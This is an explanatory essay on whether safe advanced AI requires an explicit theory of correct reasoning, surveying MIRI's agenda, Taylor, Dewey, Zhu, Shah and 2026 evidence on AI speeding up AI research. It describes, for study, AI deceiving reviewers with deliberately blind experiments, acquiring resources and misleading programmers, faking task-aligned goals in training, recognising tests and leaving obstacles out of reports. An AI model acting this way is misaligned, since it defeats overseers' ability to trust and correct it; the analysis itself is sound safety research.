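# Does Safe Advanced AI Need a Theory of Correct Reasoning?

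## The question and the ideas it rests on

A theory of correct reasoning is an explicit standard for judging whether a belief, an inference, a decision or a philosophical argument is sound. Nobody has a complete theory, but parts of one exist. Logic defines when a conclusion follows from its premises, and probability theory gives rules for revising a belief as evidence comes in. AI safety researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people want without causing serious harm, have argued since the mid-2010s about whether people can safely build and use very capable AI without a complete theory. The argument is mostly about plans, because a system that can plan over months in the real world can do great damage through a single bad plan that nobody stops.

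Suppose a company asks an AI to spend several months finding out whether the company's next model is safe and planning its release. The AI designs five experiments to bring out a certain hidden flaw, runs them, finds nothing, and recommends release. Reviewers go through the report, and the company releases the model. Each experiment is competent, its numbers are right, and the plan looks cautious, but the report combines the results incorrectly. Each experiment has a one-in-ten chance of missing the flaw if it is there. The report treats the misses as independent, which makes the chance that all five miss it 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. But all five experiments depend on one assumption about how the flaw would show itself, and when that assumption fails they all miss it, so the true chance is one in ten.

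The case is fictional, but *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper about handing safety research over to AI systems, warns of this kind of failure. It points out that an overall safety assessment can be wrong even if no single piece of evidence in it is wrong, because the uncertainties behind the pieces are correlated and the assessment models the correlation badly. Human researchers make this mistake too. The paper expects the problem to be worse when AI systems do the research, partly because they share weights and training data, and partly because developers optimise them against human review, which removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they are least likely to catch.

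Some research avoids this problem. In August 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described automated researchers that each work on one known failure of a model. Each one searches the literature, proposes a fix, trains the target model for about half an hour on one chip, and repeats the process to raise the score on safety benchmarks. Anthropic calls this work comparatively safe to automate because an objective benchmark measures whether a fix works, so the result doesn't depend on fallible human judgment. The release plan has no such benchmark. It depends on oversight, which means that people, or other AI systems acting for them, examine an AI's reasoning, plans or actions. In this case, the overseers found the plan reasonable.

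### Three ways a plan becomes dangerous

A plan is dangerous if carrying it out would cause severe or irreversible harm, whatever its author intended. The release plan is dangerous because of a bad inference, but a false belief about the model could have led to the same plan.

Sound reasoning towards a wrong goal can also produce a dangerous plan. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives a small real example from an experiment by Bird and Layzell, in which an evolutionary search algorithm had to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers. The output met the target the experimenters had written, but it wasn't what they wanted. A wrong goal is more dangerous in a more capable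 system. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so Soares and Fallenstein argue that such a system would have an incentive to acquire resources that people are using and to deceive the people who might interfere.

The AI in the release case could instead make no mistake about probability, but have come out of training with the goal of getting its successor released. It would pick the five experiments because they share a blind spot, and its report could still be word for word the same. Its reasoning would include a step like "the reviewers check experiments one at a time and rarely check how they combine". That sentence is true, and an honest system might need it to write a clearer report. Here it is a dangerous thought, meaning a step of reasoning that makes a dangerous plan likely, even if the step is valid or looks harmless.

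A plan can also go wrong because it rests on a mistaken answer to a philosophical question. An AI that runs a country's food supply might have its facts right and sincerely aim at the general welfare, but conclude that animal suffering doesn't matter. If that conclusion is wrong, its cheapest plan could do terrible harm, and the AI could not discover the mistake by measuring crop yields. Soares and Fallenstein raise the issue briefly in a footnote, suggesting that "aligned with human interests" might better read "aligned with the interests of sentient beings", which would include animals and, if anyone builds them, sentient machines. Wei Dai (2019) treats it as far more important in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*. He argues that a good long-term future appears to require right answers to many philosophical questions that people find hard. This is why he is interested in metaphilosophy,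 the study of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it succeed or fail.

These differences affect what a theory could do. A standard that covered only logic and evidence would expose the error about the five experiments. It would not catch the problem with the deliberate version of the plan, because the fault is in the goal rather than the reasoning. And it would not help with the food plan unless it also covered moral argument.

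### Reasoning well without a standard

A person can reason very well without an explicit account of what makes reasoning correct. Alex Zhu, who has written in support of formal theories of reasoning for AI, gives the example of Isaac Newton, who was extremely good at mathematics but had no formal notion of a correct proof. Logicians worked one out only in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Using this notion, a computer program can check a fully written-out proof line by line, regardless of how skilled or careful its author was.

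AI systems may be in Newton's position. Training can produce a system that draws good inferences and makes good plans even though neither the system nor its developers can state what makes an inference or a plan good. The main reason to trust the system is then its long record of success, but that record is weakest as evidence when the next plan is unlike the earlier ones and allows no second try. Zhu uses the term "zero-shot reasoning" for the ability to get a new and complex plan right at the first attempt, with justified high confidence. People have something close to this ability in mathematics, but in most other fields they rely on trial and correction.

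Soares and Fallenstein use chess to illustrate what a standard for reasoning in general would look like. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because chess moves, unlike steps in algebra, do not follow necessarily from the ones before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through the tree of all possible moves and replies. No computer can search the whole tree, but the tree defines what a best move is, so a programmer who takes a shortcut knows what it is meant to approximate and can give reasons for expecting it to work. A comparable account of reasoning would have to cover at least the reasoner's prior (the probabilities it assigns to hypotheses before seeing any evidence), how evidence changes those probabilities, the world model it uses to predict the results of actions, and the rule by which it then picks an action. But chess has fixed rules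 and a board of 64 squares, and there may not be such a tidy standard for reasoning about the world.

### Where in a system the reasoning happens

People worry most about consequentialist reasoning, which means choosing actions by predicting their results and comparing how well those results serve a goal. (This is unrelated to the moral theory of the same name.) *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives a chess program as a narrow example, since it chooses moves based on what will follow on the board. Humans reason this way across domains. A person can choose a chess move to win a game, win a tournament as a result, and use the prize money to rent a car and drive to the supermarket for milk. A system that could link actions to results across domains would be far more useful than a chess program and, for the same reason, far more dangerous.

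Behaviour alone does not always show whether a system reasons in this way, so one sometimes has to know how the system works internally. Arbital gives the example of a program that has learned to play the video game Pong. The program may look as if it moves the paddle in order to win when it is only repeating whatever won before, without predicting anything.

Jessica Taylor, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, distinguishes top-level reasoning from subsystem reasoning. Top-level reasoning is what a system does through algorithms its designers understand. Subsystem reasoning arises inside the system, for example in a trained neural network, and the designers do not understand it as an algorithm. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, has both. Its top level is a tree search, which follows promising sequences of moves and replies,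 records how well they turn out, and searches more along the ones that do well. Programmers wrote that procedure and can explain every step. Below it is the policy network, a neural network that takes in a board position and proposes moves worth searching. It acquired its millions of numerical weights through training. The designers know how the training worked, but they cannot tell from the weights what rule the network uses to prefer one move to another. That rule may or may not involve some prediction of what the moves lead to.

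In AlphaGo, the search and the training procedure explain most of the program's strength, so the opaque part contributes less. The designers of a system built around a large language model understand the training algorithm and the procedure that picks each next word, but neither contains anything one would call planning. Any planning the system does is almost entirely subsystem reasoning, even when the model writes out its steps in plain English, because readable steps are still not an algorithm that anyone understands. The faulty release plan would come from this subsystem reasoning. Taylor reconstructed the case for an explicit theory as a five-step argument that starts from this imbalance between the understood and opaque parts.

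### Four claims that sound alike

"Safe AI needs a theory of correct reasoning" can mean several things, and people on both sides have slid between them.

It can mean that the designers need the theory. They must know what they are trying to build, even though the finished system may never represent the theory, just as an aircraft contains no knowledge of aerodynamics. Soares and Fallenstein argue along these lines about delegating work to an AI. Someone who understands probability theory can ask an AI for better approximations to ideal Bayesian inference, the textbook method for updating beliefs on evidence. Without that understanding, they would have to ask for "good ways to revise how confident you are about claims" and would struggle to judge the results.

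It can also mean that the AI itself needs the theory in explicit form so that it can check its own plans. Someone who expects a capable AI to work out the theory for itself could accept this and still deny that the designers need it.

A stronger claim is that any powerful AI needs such a theory to be safe. A single powerful system that stayed safe without one would refute this, but not the weaker claim that the theory is necessary only to know that a self-improving AI is safe. In recursive self-improvement, an AI improves itself or builds better successors, which then do the same. This might turn out well by luck, but to be confident beforehand, one needs grounds for trusting every system in the chain, including successors that nobody has designed yet. Zhu is much more confident in the weaker claim than in the stronger one. In the discussion of his essay *Another take on agent foundations*,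 one critic doubts even the weaker claim, and expects a careful AI to test a change on a copy of itself and undo the change if it goes badly.

How much the theory has to cover is a separate question, which Rice and Manheim (2022) make precise in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*. Let P(x) stand for "we can understand and predict, to a satisfying degree, how the AI system x will act". A theory for building a safe agent from the ground up has to make P(x) true for at least one advanced system (∃x P(x)). A theory for predicting any system other people build, by any method, has to make it true for all of them (∀x P(x)). The second demand is far harder to meet, and an objection to it may not apply to the first. Rice and Manheim also describe a modest position that hardly anyone disputes, which claims only that theoretical work is useful, not that safety is impossible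 without it.

Soares and Fallenstein make their claim more strongly in some places than in others. Near the beginning, they expect theoretical research to make aligned systems "easier" to develop. Later, they say that when mistakes can kill people, it is crucial that certain theoretical insights come first. They worry that people might build generally intelligent systems before anyone understands reliable reasoning well enough to align them, so they do not claim that powerful AI is impossible without the theory.

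### Where the dispute came from

Their report was MIRI's technical agenda. It set out three challenges: to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, to specify goals worth pursuing, and to keep the agent cooperative while its programmers correct their mistakes. The first became highly reliable agent design, MIRI's programme for a complete, principled description of how an AI should reason and decide. Its four topics were how a reasoner can model a world that it is part of, how it should make decisions, how it should handle uncertainty about facts that follow from what it knows but that it has not had time to work out, and how it can reason about agents more intelligent than itself. The authors assumed that smarter-than-human AI was probably decades away.

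Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, shared many of MIRI's fears but drew a different conclusion. He proposed finding ways to use human judgement to direct the opaque systems that mainstream machine learning produces. In early 2017, a MIRI newsletter pointed readers to an account of why the two sides were pursuing different research and to Taylor's write-up of the motives behind agent design. Five years later, Rice and Manheim found that researchers still disagreed about how the agent-design programme was supposed to reduce risk.

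The philosophical side of the dispute is just as unsettled. *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with Dai published by the research organisation Forethought in June 2026, discussed whether people must solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AI with crucial questions about the long-run future. In another conversation Forethought published that year, the speakers questioned whether anyone could tell that an AI was superhuman at philosophy, because it is hard to evaluate philosophy beyond one's own level.

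MIRI treats an explicit theory of reasoning as a precondition of safety, and Dai would add an understanding of philosophical reasoning. Christiano and others would have AI systems learn from human judgement. Some researchers would leave the reasoning alone and restrict which plans a system may carry out, while others would inspect the reasoning and the plans as the system produces them. Much of the disagreement is about whether a theory of correct reasoning would reveal which thoughts are dangerous, and whether a compact theory exists. Anyone who hopes to do without the theory has to say how much of it their method relies on, since a reviewer who approves a plan is already applying some standard of good reasoning, even if she couldn't write it down.

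## The case that safety requires a theory of reasoning

### Planning in the part nobody understands

Taylor wrote her argument down in 2017, after talking to Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and to Nate Soares, the co-author of MIRI's agenda. She offered it as a statement of MIRI's main worry and was herself unsure about parts of it. It relies on the idea of a "pivotal act", an action big enough to decide how the arrival of advanced AI turns out, for instance by stopping anyone else from building a dangerous system. Slightly reworded, the argument runs:

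1. The first AI systems that can carry out a pivotal act will be good at consequentialist reasoning.
2. AI development as it normally proceeds will not produce good consequentialist reasoning at the top level.
3. So the first systems that can carry out a pivotal act will do their good consequentialist reasoning in subsystems.
4. Consequentialist reasoning in a subsystem will probably come with a more or less random goal, which will not match human interests.
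5. So normal development will produce systems that can carry out pivotal acts and have the wrong goals, and they will cause a catastrophe.

"Good" here means roughly as good as people. People can predict what an organisation of other people will do, carry out plans that take years, and collect skills and money because these help with nearly any later goal. No AI system could do these things when Taylor wrote. By June 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI agents could run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents, which is partway to what she had in mind.

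Taylor expected the planning to end up in subsystems because nobody has a theory of good reasoning that designers could write into the top level, and theory usually lags behind practice. One of her examples is a program that learns to play video games by repeatedly keeping the strategies that score well and combining them into new ones. The designers understand this procedure completely. But given enough computing power, strategies that do their own planning will come to dominate, and the designers will not know how those strategies choose their moves.

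Taylor also described how her expectation could prove wrong. The result of a Go position follows from the rules, but nobody has time to work it out, so AlphaGo's tree search estimates it. The search handles this logical uncertainty without a general theory of it, and its designers still understand it well. If AI had kept developing this way, designers might have known enough for practical purposes. But designers don't understand large language models as well, so Taylor's expectation about normal development looks better supported than it did in 2017.

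Taylor had described MIRI as believing that a small core of good reasoning exists and that AI capabilities depend on it. Soares corrected this, saying that he expects people to be able to build extremely capable systems without understanding good reasoning, and that he would be noticeably less worried if they couldn't. Nobody could then build a dangerous system before a theory of good reasoning existed. His concern is that systems built without the theory will be much harder to align. People who have it would be better placed to make the important planning happen in "transparent boxes rather than black boxes". The rapid progress of AI without a theory is therefore not evidence against Soares's view, since he predicted it. However, he assumes that good reasoning has a short description, which many researchers doubt.

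Cotton-Barratt accepted that, logically, any planning that isn't at the top level must be in subsystems, and he had no firm opinion about what normal development would produce. He was most sceptical of the argument's opening claim, because the first systems able to carry out a pivotal act might plan only within certain domains, much as AlphaGo predicts the consequences of moves but doesn't model consequences in the physical world. He therefore thought limiting the domains was a promising approach, though he wasn't fully reassured, because some domains are broad enough for a misbehaving system to do great damage. Another commenter thought the argument didn't need the opening claim, because people and AI systems working together will probably carry out the first pivotal act, and the parts of that arrangement that nobody understands could cause the same problems.

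He was torn about the random goal, because training keeps the systems that do well at a task, so one might expect it to favour goals that fit the task. Taylor answered that planners with very different goals take many of the same intermediate steps. A system whose goal is to do its job and a system that has another goal but needs to get through training will both do the job well, so it is hard to tell from success in training which of the two has emerged. She thought it possible, though not likely, that the goal would match the task if a system's survival depended directly on how well it did the task. Most of the argument now depends on this exchange, because the planning has ended up inside trained networks, and which goals come with it is largely an empirical question that no theory of correct reasoning would settle by itself.

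Cotton-Barratt thought the catastrophe quite likely if the systems were extremely powerful and less likely if they were only moderately powerful. Taylor said that the ability to carry out a pivotal act already implied great power. Cotton-Barratt replied that acts which stabilise the world might become possible before acts which destroy it. Or there might never be a single system that powerful, he said, only many weaker ones whose different wrong goals need not add up to a disaster. Taylor agreed that the case with many systems was messier, but worried that misaligned systems would find ways to cooperate.

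Even if the whole argument is right, the theory alone would not make AI safe. Taylor points out that a planner still needs the right objective when its designers understand how it works. At most, the theory gives designers a planner whose objective they can find and set.

### Small mistakes made early

The same year, Daniel Dewey put together a case that doesn't depend on any claim about goals inside networks. He led work on technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, a funder that had to decide how much to support MIRI. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write down why agent design mattered. In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (Dewey, 2017), he explains that the detailed versions neither persuaded them nor seemed to capture what MIRI believed, so he used a simple one instead.

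Advanced AI will have a huge effect on the world, and beyond some level of capability people may no longer be able to correct it. Designers who lack a satisfying description of how an AI should reason and make decisions don't really know what they are doing, so they will probably make many mistakes. Even minor mistakes are likely to leave the system badly misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what people want. A catastrophe is therefore likely unless the designers first understand reasoning deeply.

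This argument depends heavily on how often a mistake is fatal. Suppose designers make 100 independent mistakes. If each has a 3% chance of being fatal, the chance that none is fatal is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. If each has a 0.1% chance, it is about 90%. Nobody has data that would distinguish these cases for a kind of system that doesn't exist yet.

Dewey sees the case as an appeal to basic science. People such as Faraday, Maxwell and Turing worked on things they found fundamentally confusing, and discovered truths that nobody could easily have predicted. Basic science also gives engineers a language for stating what a system will do under given conditions, and helps them design better tests. Dewey doubted, however, that MIRI's version of basic science would apply to real AI systems.

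Soares replied that this was a decent summary, but he reworded the claim about minor mistakes. In his version, designers can make many small-looking mistakes early on that leave the resulting system extremely difficult to align. He compared them to a decision in the early 1970s by the designers of the programming language C, who marked the end of a piece of text with a zero instead of storing its length at the start. This seemingly small choice has been a major source of security holes ever since, because a program that copies such text without checking its length can write past the memory set aside for it.

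Soares also doesn't think advanced AI must be free of bugs or literally proven safe. If a design has a serious flaw, he expects the system most likely won't work. It might also be misaligned so obviously that the developers know not to release it. A careful team that fails would most probably do so by getting stuck, either because it can't build the system or because it can see that the system is misaligned but can't fix it in a reasonable time.

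This is easier to believe than a story in which one mistake kills everyone, but a team stuck with a visibly misaligned system does no harm as long as it keeps the system switched off and nobody releases a similar one. The argument for catastrophe therefore needs a further premise about competition or deadlines. Given that premise, a theory of reasoning is one way to get the team unstuck before somebody else releases a similar system.

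Soares and Dewey also disagreed about what kind of failure the theory would prevent. Dewey thought its value lay in protecting against problems nobody had foreseen. Soares put more weight on kinds of failure he considered easy to foresee. A system might optimise a measure that tracks the intended goal while the system is weak but stops tracking it once the system is strong, or it might gain by misleading its programmers. He did not claim that each research topic prevents a particular failure. MIRI studied logical uncertainty, for example, because any system that reasons realistically about the physical world must deal with it, and developers who understand how a system reasons have a better chance of directing it. One reader replied that this sounded like choosing research without regard to specific failures.

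### How much theory would be enough

Supporters of agent design have given several accounts of what the research has to achieve, which Rice and Manheim sort into four arguments. The one they call incidental utility is only that the research is of some use. Dai, for instance, has argued that work on decision theory helps people understand failures caused by flawed decision procedures.

The more ambitious deconfusion argument is that people are too confused about what agents and minds are to align one, and must become less confused first, even if that produces no exact theory. MIRI researchers have compared the present situation to planning a Moon landing before anyone has invented calculus. Rice and Manheim count Soares's reply to Dewey as an example of this argument. Abram Demski, another MIRI researcher, doubts that a "true rationality" exists, but still considers safety work fairly hopeless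 while people remain so confused.

The precise specification argument requires a theory good enough to build one safe agent from the ground up, which Demski expects people to manage at some point. The prediction argument requires a theory that covers any AI system, which is harder to produce. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had made this argument, although some critics seem to attribute it to MIRI. John Wentworth, an independent supporter, does make it. He compares the theory he wants to statistical mechanics, which adds no new laws to quantum mechanics but lets physicists predict things they could never calculate in practice from the underlying laws.

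These differences affect what would count as success. Taylor's argument requires precise specification, because somebody has to write the transparent planner. Dewey's basic case might need only better understanding, but Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thinks an imprecise theory is too many steps away from a working system to help align one. A theory is precise in Rice and Manheim's sense if people can build further levels of theory on it, as economists hoped to build an account of inflation and recessions on an account of individual preferences.

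### A plan that has to work the first time

Zhu's 2018 post on zero-shot reasoning explains why one might want that much precision. The less a plan resembles anything people have done before, the more attempts they need, and Zhu doesn't think extreme care can replace those attempts. He sees a difference in kind between thinking very hard about a plan without finding an error and being able to prove that it works under plausible assumptions. Correct arithmetic was critically important to Intel, yet the company sold Pentium processors that made mistakes in division. It now relies on formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification. The *Annals of Mathematics*, probably the most prestigious journal in its field, once accepted a paper claiming to prove a result and another claiming to prove its negation.

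He gives the example of a plan with 20 parts that must all work. The planner believes that each part is 99.9% reliable, so if the parts fail independently, the plan should succeed with probability 0.999²⁰, or about 98%. But the planner has overlooked something in three of the parts, which work only 80% of the time, so the true probability is 0.999¹⁷ × 0.8³, or about 50%. Larger plans do much worse. With 100 parts and the same share of weak ones (15), the planner expects about 90%, but the true probability is 0.999⁸⁵ × 0.8¹⁵, or about 3%.

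Nearly all of the loss comes from the parts the planner is wrong about. In the smaller plan, the 17 sound parts together account for less than two percentage points, so extra care on them would achieve almost nothing. The planner would have to find the three weak parts, but by assumption she doesn't know there are any. Zhu therefore wants a guarantee that the plan covers every relevant case, which he thinks would have to resemble a proof. He wants a framework in which an algorithm can check whether a line of reasoning is sound, as a proof checker already does in mathematics, though he doesn't expect certainty about the physical world.

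Most human projects can do without this, because people can try again. Zhu notes that running a company involves a great deal of trial and correction, so his example doesn't apply to it. He has in mind a drastic form of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI goes through an "intelligence explosion" within a year and ends up with close to the best possible algorithms for intelligence. He expects people to build such an AI eventually, because there are always incentives to build more powerful systems and keeping people in the loop would slow the process down. Such an AI would need strong grounds for trusting its successors to keep its goals, and logicians have found obstacles to that kind of trust even in idealised cases.

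Zhu doesn't think training can solve the problem, since people have too few examples of good first-time reasoning outside mathematics to train an AI on. At best, the AI would be like Newton, skilled at reasoning but without a standard for judging it.

He attaches three probabilities to his views:

| Claim | Zhu's credence |
|---|---|
| People need to formalise zero-shot reasoning before they can build AI systems that enable a pivotal act | about 20% |
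| People need to formalise it before they can build a recursively self-improving AI that is knowably safe | about 85% |
| Conceptual progress on it is likely to bring progress on neighbouring problems, such as keeping an AI open to correction | about 70% |

The gap between 20% and 85% is easy to overlook. Zhu thinks that even without the theory, people can probably build AI powerful enough to change the world's situation. They might then use that AI to prevent a reckless intelligence explosion, which would give them more time to develop the theory. Quoting the 85% as the chance that safe AI needs a theory of reasoning leaves out two qualifiers, self-improvement and the word "knowably".

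Zhu would also do without the theory, even for self-improving AI, if openness to correction were simple enough for a trained model to learn and grew stronger as the model became more capable, and if it were easy to keep parts of the system from developing goals of their own. He thinks it unlikely that all of this is true, and suspects that people would need something like the theory to be confident that it is.

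### Testing instead of proving

The example with 20 parts assumes that nobody tests the plan along the way. Suppose somebody does, and catches and repairs 90% of the failures in the three weak parts. Each of these parts then causes a failure 2% of the time instead of 20%, and the plan succeeds with probability 0.999¹⁷ × 0.98³, or about 92.5%. The same testing raises the 100-part plan's chance of success from 3% to about 68%. Ordinary testing can thus recover much of the reliability lost to the planner's blind spots, provided that failures show up before they do irreversible harm.

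Shah's reply to Zhu relies on this kind of correction. He doesn't expect powerful AI to be a maximiser of an explicit score that any change might redirect towards a random goal. If somebody makes one component worse, he expects the system to perform worse, not to turn against people. He gives the example of OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. A bug once penalised its players for reaching level 25, and such bugs mostly make learning less efficient. A competent AI that wanted to change itself could make a copy with the change, test it on problems where the change might help or hurt, and undo the change if the results were bad. Shah thinks he could improve a human this way if he had a tool he understood reasonably well and could experiment first, and he sees no reason to expect an advanced AI to be less careful.

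Another commenter objected that some changes damage the process that does the checking. Eurisko, an early self-modifying program, damaged itself this way, and its programmer had to notice that it had stopped working and restart it. A subtler change might appear to affect only an AI's actions but also alter the values the AI later uses to judge them. The AI would then evaluate the change by its new values, find no reason to reverse it, and leave it in place.

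Zhu answers Shah along similar lines. He pictures a self-improving AI that carries out a plan for a while, then re-evaluates and updates it, millions or billions of times. He wants zero-shot reasoning mainly so that no round of re-evaluation introduces a critical error, and he worries that parts of the system with goals of their own could take over the checking. Arithmetic can support his concern about errors. If each round has a one-in-a-million chance of introducing an error that nobody ever corrects, the chance of at least one such error in a million rounds is about 63%.

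But that calculation keeps the risk per round constant, and Shah sees no reason why it should stay that high. An AI could spend some of its early effort improving its own checks. If the risk halved with each round, the total over any number of rounds would never exceed twice the risk of the first. He also thinks people should stay involved and the AI should keep learning from them what to do next, so that nobody has to get everything right at the start. He doubts that formalising good reasoning would stop parts of a system from developing their own goals, because an idealised theory of induction has the same problem.

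Neither of them can establish how reliable the checks would be. In the example, the figure of 92.5% assumes that the checks fail independently of the plan. If there is a one-in-five chance that they share the planner's blind spots and catch nothing in the weak parts, the plan's chance of success drops to about 84%. A shared blind spot is more likely when an AI tests copies of itself, because the tester and the copy had the same training.

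Recent models add a difficulty that Shah's proposal didn't face in 2018. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's system card of November 2026, which reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than the previous version did. The model was also more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. If a copy can tell that it is in a test, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. This doesn't refute Shah, since people can make tests harder to recognise, but a 90% catch rate measured on programs that didn't recognise the test may not hold for programs that do.

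Testing also relies on part of a theory of reasoning. Testers must decide what counts as a failure and judge how far their results apply to untested problems. These are questions about evidence and induction. Shah's approach needs workable answers to them, though probably far less than a complete account of how an agent should think.

### How fast AI is improving AI

Zhu wrote that work on formalising zero-shot reasoning would most likely prove unhelpful if takeoff was slow, meaning that AI moved gradually from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He gave this a probability of about 20%. With a slow takeoff, he would feel much better about leaving the problem to a later society with advanced AI, because he expects it to be more stable and to have time to solve the problem. The urgency of his argument therefore depends on how fast AI comes to improve itself, and some evidence on this has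 appeared since 2026.

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and that its engineers on average shipped eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. More code does not necessarily mean proportionally faster progress. The company also said that no AI system could yet design and develop its own successor without people.

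In November, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its researchers had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. They found that benchmark scores for the company's models, including unreleased ones, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval, given in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, runs from 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Its researchers attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, as CNA reported in *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, but cautioned that this figure was uncertain.

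Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. Also, benchmarks measure well-specified tasks, and a model can improve at these faster than at choosing what to research.

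Even taken at face value, the findings do not describe the process Zhu had in mind, because people still direct the research at Anthropic. METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own. But it saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role, and found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would slow progress over the next year. Forecasters had expected less. Mowshowitz recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

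A doubled pace doesn't necessarily mean that the process has become self-sustaining. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model AI progress as feedback loops in which better AI speeds up research and faster research produces better AI. Each link in a loop has an elasticity, the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by 1%, and the loop's effect depends on the product of these elasticities. In a rough calculation, they found that the loops were not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but seemed to be getting stronger. METR, where Cunningham works, published a note on the paper in July, so the calculation probably doesn't account for what his METR colleagues found at Anthropic in the autumn.

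*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses a similar idea through a single number, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Above 1, improvements grow from one development cycle to the next, and below 1 they die away. Fast progress alone does not show that the number is above 1. For example, if every gain of 1% leads to a further gain of 0.5% in the next cycle, then 0.25%, and so on, the total comes to 2%, so steady human work would produce twice the progress it would produce alone, with no runaway. The paper warns that a system can also pass the threshold before anyone sees progress accelerate. This would make it hard to wait for clear signs of an intelligence explosion before deciding whether a theory is necessary.

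The most immediate effect is on the checks that Shah relies on. By June, human code review had already become the limiting step inside Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. That gives the company a reason to have AI do more of the reviewing, much as Zhu's prediction that people in the loop would be a bottleneck suggested. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue that existing data may not show whether oversight can keep up, and propose ways to measure it. Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one, and plans to have stronger monitoring of its own AI development in place by then, as Luisa Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. In its August risk report, the company placed its models below that threshold. In its *Review of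 the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

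## How much of correct reasoning has been formalised

Researchers have formal accounts of four parts of correct reasoning: learning from evidence, forming beliefs about mathematics one hasn't worked out, choosing an action, and trusting a successor. Theorems support all four accounts, but mostly under conditions that no real AI system meets.

### Learning from evidence

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis h after one has seen evidence e:

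P(h|e) = P(e|h) × P(h) / P(e)

A hypothesis gains probability if it made the evidence more likely than its rivals did. Suppose the company in the release case initially puts the probability that its model has the hidden flaw at 20%, and its experiments never raise a false alarm. After five clean results, the probability of a flaw under Bayes' rule depends on whether the experiments miss it independently. If they do, the probability is (0.2 × 0.00001) / (0.2 × 0.00001 + 0.8), or about one in 400,000. If they all depend on one assumption, it is (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8), or about 2.4%.

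The rule keeps a reasoner consistent, but the reasoner has to supply the hypotheses and their starting probabilities. If the AI had given even a 10% chance to a shared blind spot, its answer would have been about 0.25%, a thousand times higher than the one in its report.

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to supply both. He imagined a reasoner that receives data one bit at a time and has to predict the next bit. Every computer program counts as a hypothesis, and each program that outputs the data seen so far has a weight of 2 to the minus its length in bits. The total weight behind some data x is

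M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is essentially M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x). A 10-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit program, so simpler explanations have an advantage until the data contradict them.

The guarantee is easy to derive if we think of each hypothesis as an expert, as Demski and Garrabrant (2019) suggest in *Embedded Agency*. If an expert starts with weight w, the mixture of all the experts must give any data at least w times the probability that this expert gives them. An expert that takes 1,000 bits to write down has weight 2^(−1000), so the mixture can never fall more than 1,000 bits behind it in total, however long the data go on. Falling one bit behind means giving the data half the probability. Solomonoff induction therefore does almost as well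 in the long run as any predictor a computer could run. Its hypotheses would also have included the shared blind spot, because some of the programs describe worlds in which the experiments share one.

Nobody can carry it out, however, because calculating the sum requires knowing which programs will eventually output the data. No algorithm can decide that for every program, since some run for ever without producing anything further. Running more programs for longer pushes the estimate up towards the true value, but we never know how far below it the estimate still is. The weights also depend on which universal computer runs the programs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that a badly chosen computer can make the prior "dogmatic", so that the reasoner begins heavily committed to one view.

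Solomonoff also left the reasoner outside the world it was predicting. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, extends Solomonoff's method to action by choosing the actions with the highest expected reward under his weights. AIXI is like a person playing a video game, who presses buttons and watches the screen but isn't in the game. Its hypotheses include only worlds that a program could compute. AIXI itself is uncomputable, so, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out, none of its hypotheses is a world that contains a second AIXI.

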